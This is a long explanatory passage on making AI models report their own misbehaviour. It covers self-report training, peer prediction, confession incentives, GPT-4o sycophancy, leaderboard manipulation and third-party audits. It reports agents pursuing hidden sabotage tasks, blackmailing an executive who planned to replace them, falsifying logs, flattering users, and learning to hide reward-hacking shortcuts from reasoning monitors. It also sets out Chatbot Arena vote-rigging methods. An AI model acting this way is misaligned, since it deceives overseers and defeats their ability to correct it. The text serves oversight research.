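Confessions and interrogations come after an agent has acted, when it may already have leaked a file or installed a backdoor. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to report misbehavior as it happens. They used 45 simulated environments in which an agent had a hidden task alongside the user's task. In the records of the agents' actions, they inserted a call to a reporting tool next to each action that served the hidden task. They then fine-tuned each of three models to imitate about 400 pairs of these records.

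In 15 new environments, they measured how often an agent completed its hidden task without anyone detecting it:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

GPT-4.1 still completed hidden tasks about as often as before, so the improvement came from the reports. The agents almost never reported themselves when they had done nothing wrong. Lee and colleagues compared self-reporting with monitoring by a second copy of GPT-4.1, set to raise false alarms on 5% of honest runs. The monitor missed 38 to 46% of the attacks that the agents reported.

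Because all the training examples involved agents told to misbehave, Lee and colleagues also tested agents that had received no such instruction. An agent managing a company's email discovered that an executive wanted to replace it, and had the chance to blackmail him or leak confidential information. Trained agents that did such things also called the reporting tool, and undetected misconduct became rarer with more training examples.

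Lee and colleagues wanted to create a habit so closely tied to misconduct that an agent would find it hard to do one without the other. They weren't trying to make the models honest, and such a habit doesn't require the agent to value honesty. It does require the agent to recognise its behaviour as misconduct, which an agent with a mild preference for one brand of shoe might never do.

### Peer prediction between models

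A confession judge must be able to check what a model admits. Qiu and colleagues wanted a method that would work even if the overseer was too weak to check anything, and they turned to peer prediction. In their version, several models answer a question. A small model, called the expert, then estimates how likely each answer was, first without seeing any other answer and then after seeing one. If $A_s$ is the answer being scored and $P_j$ is the probability given by expert $j$, the score is

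$$S_s = \sum_{t \neq s} \sum_j \big[\log P_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P_j(A_t)\big]$$

Suppose the expert gives Bob's answer a 10% probability and raises it to 30% after reading Alice's answer. Alice earns ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10. If her answer instead misleads the expert into lowering the probability to 5%, she loses 0.69. A model that understands a problem can help the expert predict both right answers and common mistakes.

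Qiu and colleagues prove two theorems about this score. The first assumes that all the models share the same prior beliefs about how answers are related. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. The second allows beliefs to differ, provided that they are all drawn from one population and don't differ without limit. Honesty is then within $\epsilon$ of each model's best choice, with probability $1-\delta$, if the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

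$$16\,k\,\ln(k + N/\delta), \qquad k = B/\epsilon$$

Here $N$ is the number of possible answers, and $B$ is the sum of a limit on how much one answer can reveal about another and a limit on how far beliefs differ. With $B = 2$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a question with four options needs about 1,500 participants and as many experts. If an answer can be any text of up to about 1,000 characters, the question needs roughly 1.6 million of each. Smaller groups may work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

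The main training experiment used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B as participants, one of them instructed to deceive, and a 135-million-parameter model as the expert. Qiu and colleagues first made an 8B model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs, each containing a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer. This restored most of the accuracy the model had lost, and worked better than using the verdicts of an LLM judge, even one with 7 billion parameters.

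Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert, but LLM judges failed at much smaller size gaps. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. Honest and misleading testimony have very different effects on a juror who must rely on the witness, but a juror who can work out the answer alone learns little from either.

The same reasoning implies that peer prediction should get worse as the expert gets better. In a test with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct:

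| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135B | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, correct answers tended to get lower scores than wrong ones. Results also varied by subject, with a correlation between average score and average accuracy of 0.80 in mathematics and −0.56 in general knowledge. A developer would therefore need some questions with known answers to find out whether to trust a particular expert on a particular subject.

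The deceptive models in these tests didn't coordinate. Each had separate instructions to give false but convincing answers. This makes deception easier to detect, because their false answers may differ from one another, while honest models have the truth in common. The theorems don't cover collusion either. Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of deceivers among four participants. With a 7B expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but two or three scored better. With a much smaller expert, two deceivers still scored worse, and the results with three were mixed.

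Qiu and colleagues checked that the method wasn't merely rewarding similarity. It followed the same trend when participants came from different model families and when half of them were deceptive. But none of these tests gave the deceptive participants the same false story to tell, or gave the honest ones a shared mistaken belief, such as the brand preferences that Parikh found in models from different developers.

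For a more realistic test, they used a model that RLHF had made misleading in Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiment. The trend was again similar. However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs that had made the original training unrealistic and easy to exploit. After fixing them in one experiment, they no longer found evidence that RLHF had taught the model to mislead. Carroll also worked on the peer-prediction paper. The model is still useful for testing deception that no prompt requested, but it may not resemble what ordinary training produces.

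### When a report has consequences

Confessing carries no penalty only because OpenAI rewards the confession separately from the original answer. A developer who reads that a model cheated will probably want to close the loophole, retrain the model or delay its release. Suppose judges verify 90% of true admissions and accept 50% of false denials, each for a reward of 1, and an admission also carries a penalty of $c$. The expected reward is then $0.9 - c$ for admitting and 0.5 for denying, so the model does better by denying whenever $c$ exceeds 0.4. The same condition applies to a bribed reviewer.

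The size of $c$ depends on the model's goals. A model that pursues only its current reward has no reason to care what the developer does later. A schemer might care a great deal, and a reward for confessing may be too small to influence it.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested such a threshold by training small models. In one task, a model had to say whether a program was correct. Answering "correct" always earned a reward of $b$, because no test can prove that a program has no bugs. Answering "buggy" earned $r$, but only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed. If the model finds such an input for a buggy program with probability $p$, it should stay honest about buggy programs when $pr > b$. Across seven set-ups, including logic puzzles and school mathematics, honesty collapsed in most runs well below this threshold, and no run above it ended in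 collapse.

Honesty survived in some runs just below the threshold because the model got better at finding bugs before it stopped trying. This suggests starting with a large reward for verified honesty and reducing it once the model has become good at earning it. On the harder logic puzzles, models trained this way were still at least 67% honest when the reward was reduced to a level at which models trained from the start fell to between 4% and 15%. But when the reward was too large, with $pr$ three times $b$, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Rewarding confessions too much could similarly produce many false ones.

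Training can also discourage admissions by accident. When a model fails a task and says so, ordinary reinforcement learning makes the whole response less likely, including the admission. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, found this pressure against admissions in every relevant group of responses they examined. In a small pilot, shielding the admission from this pressure raised the rate of admissions by 19 percentage points. Rewarding a confession separately from the task keeps the confession from being penalized for the task's failure.

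In the main experiment, the average rate at which models admitted failure fell modestly, from 68% to 63%. The larger problem was that the rate varied unpredictably between runs of the same training procedure. Across 20 runs, models solved between 34% and 49% of problems but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. Changing only how the computer grouped its calculations, which alters tiny rounding errors, could move the rate from 19% to 85%, so a developer who tested honesty after one run would learn little about how honest the model would be after the next.

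These results matter for self-report fine-tuning and the reporting tool, the two methods that use imitation, because both teach a behaviour once and do nothing to maintain it. If a developer later trained agents to finish tasks and stopped any run in which an agent reported itself, agents would get more reward by not reporting. Feng and colleagues found that directly rewarding reports can strengthen the behaviour while a model still reports occasionally, but can't restore it once the model has stopped.

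Using a lie detector to punish lies can teach a model either to be honest or to lie in ways the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025) found both outcomes in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, where they used a detector to help label training data. *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that when a training method samples and scores many answers, the model can discover that undetected lies score highest. This is harder to learn with direct preference optimisation, which uses a single pair of answers per prompt.

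Peer prediction does not penalize a model for admitting a fault, but other incentives can still affect its answer. If the answer also decides whether a developer releases the model, the score must outweigh that incentive. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments, the late o3 checkpoint that broke promises when it believed its grader rewarded finishing the task was also more willing to falsify figures in a log under the same belief. Honest answers given under an honesty reward may therefore be a poor guide to what such a model will report when it expects to be rewarded for something else.

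Penalising a model for drifting from its starting behaviour offers partial protection, and it helped keep models honest in the lie-detector experiments. When Feng and colleagues applied such a penalty to failed answers, it roughly halved the variation in admissions between runs, though their smallest models then solved fewer problems. The penalty preserves whatever honesty a model already has, so it can't help with a model that conceals its faults from the start.

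## Records from deployed systems and from developers' reports on their own models

Most of the training experiments used small models or invented situations. Companies that run chatbots for millions of people have also published accounts of what went wrong, and outsiders have analysed data that public rating systems release. These records involve real stakes, but they usually lack a comparison in which only one thing changed, and whoever wrote the account often has a stake in how it is received.

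### Thumbs-up ratings and a flattering chatbot

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had recognised a problem by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's standing instructions, and that on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

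OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

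Suppose, for example, that a flattering answer loses 0.5 points on the main signal and gains 1 point on user ratings. If ratings make up 10% of the total reward and the main signal makes up the rest, flattery lowers the total by 0.35 points, so training discourages it. If ratings make up 40%, flattery raises the total by 0.10 points, so training encourages it. The two effects cancel when ratings make up one third of the reward, and a small increase in their weight near that level can make training reward a habit it had discouraged.

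A user who clicks thumbs-up because they enjoy being agreed with accurately reports what they enjoyed, but the click doesn't record whether the advice was good. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The final check had the same weakness as the training. Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, who liked it, judging by their thumbs-up rates, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". It has since promised to block releases over such behaviour even when the numbers look good.

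OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no results for a version trained without the user ratings, so how much the ratings contributed remains uncertain. The company also had an interest in presenting the failure as a technical problem it could fix. Its admission that it overruled its own testers is easier to believe because it is embarrassing. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who considers any training on thumbs-up data risky. The experiments in which models learned to manipulate susceptible simulated users support that worry, though they can't show what happened inside GPT-4o.

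### Choosing which model to enter

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes and publishes a ranking. Developers advertise high rankings, so they have a stake in how visitors vote and in which version of a model they enter.

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and reported that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one it released. The released version ranked around 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

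Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. A few large developers could test variants this way and publish only the result they preferred. If 27 variants are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of votes. As a test, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model and got scores 17 points apart.

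LMArena replied that choosing the best variant isn't just luck, because variants differ and a developer that tests many can find one that people really prefer. It also said that it publishes scores only for released models, and that these keep receiving new votes. This answers part of the criticism well. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, with the same measurement error as before. The top variant's measured score will then be about 45 points above the average, of which 36 points are real and 9 are luck, and new votes will gradually remove the 9 points due to luck.

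However, the other 36 points only mean that visitors to the site prefer the model. If they like flattery or long answers, a developer can select a model for those traits, and visitors will keep voting for it. OpenAI's user test had the same problem.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open models had received 30% between them. In their experiment, adding data from the site to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that an LLM judge scores ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how human voters would react.

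The critics also had a stake, since several of them worked at Cohere, a smaller developer whose models compete in the ranking. They counted other companies' private variants partly by asking anonymous models who had made them, which models sometimes get wrong. But LMArena did not dispute that private testing took place, and the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on the count.

### Rigging the votes

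A developer or a fan could also vote dishonestly. The site hides the models' names until after the vote, but Yangsibo Huang and colleagues showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) that an attacker can identify which model wrote an answer with more than 95% accuracy. In an offline simulation of the site, about a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking.

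With about 190 models, the favoured model appears in only 1% of contests, so an attacker who waits for it before voting wastes most of their time. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found a faster way in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*. The formula estimates all the scores together, so a vote can help a model that isn't in the contest. If the favoured model's closest rival faces a weak opponent, the attacker votes for the opponent to lower the rival's score. In tests on 1.7 million past votes, a few hundred rigged votes could move a model up the ranking. This is a practical version of manipulating the Borda count by lying about a third answer.

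Some of LMArena's staff worked with Huang and colleagues on defences. The site already limited how often people could vote and looked for bots and suspicious users, and the group proposed adding logins and further checks that voters are human. These measures make an attack more expensive, but they do less against a company's employees who vote by hand and sincerely prefer its style. Both studies simulated their attacks, so they show that rigging was feasible at the time but not that anyone did it.

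LMArena has since made its default ranking adjust for style. It adds the differences in length and formatting between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula, so a model gets no credit for wins that these features predict. The adjustment doesn't cover flattery, which is harder to measure. LMArena also became a company in 2025 and began selling evaluations to model developers, so some of the firms it ranks are now its customers.

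### Community Notes with real partisans

LMArena treats every vote alike unless it suspects abuse, whereas X's Community Notes algorithm adjusts for raters' political leanings. Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand found in *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (2022) that participants in an early version of Community Notes tended to rate notes by political opponents as less helpful.

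Published notes seem to be accurate, at least on some subjects. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) checked 205 published notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand (2025) found that published notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. They argue that biased raters can't explain this, because a note needs support from raters on both sides to be published.

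That argument depends on how well the rule works. A partisan group can't easily get a slanted note published, but it may be able to block an accurate one, as coordinated raters blocked notes in Truong and colleagues' simulations. If everyone on one side marks an accurate note as unhelpful because it embarrasses their party, the algorithm will treat the note as slanted. If one side did this more often, its posts would carry fewer notes. The ratings alone can't show whether people objected to a note sincerely.

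The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (2025) found that X had published fewer than 10% of 1.76 million proposed notes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) examined 283 misleading posts about the American election for which someone had written an accurate note. In 74% of cases, X wasn't showing the note to all users. These figures don't prove sabotage, since many notes are poor or get too few ratings. The simulated system also withheld many helpful notes even when every rater was honest.

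Delay also reduces the system's effect. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) compared posts that received notes with similar posts that didn't. Notes reduced reposts by 46% after they appeared, but by only 12% over a post's whole life, because much of the sharing had already happened. The rule seems better at keeping slanted notes from readers than at stopping partisans from blocking accurate ones.

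### A penalty that reached a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which provides a report from the model itself in addition to those from users and voters. Developers read this reasoning to catch shortcuts, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. This works only as long as the shortcuts continue to appear in the written reasoning.

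*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives further details. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model. The 61% refers to how often terms related to cheating appeared in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that tend to indicate cheating became 26% more common.

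If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start the figures would be:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On this estimate, unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled. The number of shortcuts the model did mention fell by only about a tenth, so it must also have used fewer of the telltale words when mentioning them. Someone who tracked those words would have seen what looked like a large improvement while the model was cheating more.

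To see why the penalty had this effect, suppose that a shortcut earns 1 point and that an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time, for an average of 0.3 points. The grader deducts 1 point whenever it detects a shortcut. It detects 90% of shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning and 20% of the others.

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0.1 |
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.3 |
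| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 0.8 |

The penalty makes an open shortcut worse than an honest attempt, as the developer would want, but it also makes a silent shortcut the best choice. A harsher penalty would help only if it exceeded 3.5 points, and a penalty that large would do more harm whenever the grader wrongly flagged an honest answer as dishonest.

As with Cundy and Gleave's lie detector, training reinforces whichever responses score well, including those that happen to leave out the shortcut, so the model doesn't need to plan any of this.

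In the example, both kinds of shortcut earn 0.8 if the grader can't see the reasoning. Training still rewards cheating but no longer rewards hiding it, so people who read the reasoning outside training can find the problem and fix the task. Google cited the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Confession training also gives a separate reward for disclosure.

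Google's record is better than most because it includes a comparison. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in a similar run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the grader. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, but it comes from only two runs, and Feng and colleagues found that even runs of the same procedure can differ greatly by chance.

An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI had GPT-4o check a stronger model's reasoning for cheating, which worked well. When OpenAI added GPT-4o's verdict to the reward, light training improved the stronger model's behaviour, but with heavier training it learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

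Other developers have had similar accidents. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, among other things, that reasoning had been exposed to grading pressure. Models may also differ in how easily they learn to conceal. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet.

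### Anthropic's report on its own models

Developers also report on their own models, and a finding of high risk could delay a valuable product. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. The argument rests on several claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from such misalignment if it existed. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and so is not a neutral reviewer.

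Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

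The reason for the agreement matters for later models, because a low risk rating that depends on weak capabilities can quickly go out of date. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has a 5% chance of being badly misaligned and, if it is, a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.1%. If the next model is more capable and the second figure rises to 40%, the overall risk becomes 2%, even though the chance of misalignment is the same.

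The only inside evidence Jurkovic and colleagues read was Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither. METR says it made only minor changes in response to the company's comments and kept its conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but reviewers who know a company can veto their work may soften criticism in advance, and the public may never hear of a review that a company blocks. Companies that expect bad reviews can also decline to commission any.

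A second disagreement was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

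The public statement was defensible, and a single figure just under a round number doesn't prove a motive. Economists could detect inflated exam scores in New York because they could see where thousands of scores clustered. With only one estimate from one developer, the best check is to look at the underlying evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

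### Who chooses the evaluator, who pays and who can redact

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced closer access for METR in October. Six METR staff now have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools much as employees do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

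| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Control over publication | No veto | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

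*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) presents the loss of the veto as the main news. This change is a real improvement on the terms of METR's October review. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious stake, but METR still needs companies to give it access, and its influence depends largely on that access. Under the Gujarat reform, by contrast, plants no longer chose their own auditors.

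Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent enough. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that financial auditors with such ties would have to withdraw, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic published its terms a month later. They ban vetoes, which answers part of the complaint, but Anthropic still decides whether the arrangement continues. Social ties don't prove bias, and METR's published criticisms are evidence that it doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic does.

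In METR's first assessment after the announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

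Anthropic's reason may well be sincere, since the details that would convince a sceptic could also help a competitor. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but that is better than trusting Anthropic's, because METR has less to gain from a favourable conclusion. A second evaluator with the same access could test METR's judgement. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

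State laws are beginning to make some of this reporting compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers (November 2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, reports that the law sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Under these laws, the developer still has to notice an incident and decide that it counts, so protection for employees who disagree is useful.

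Illinois's SB 315 will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These developers will then no longer be able to avoid an outside check by declining to invite one. As in Gujarat, the honesty of the audits will probably depend on whether auditors must please the developer to be hired again.
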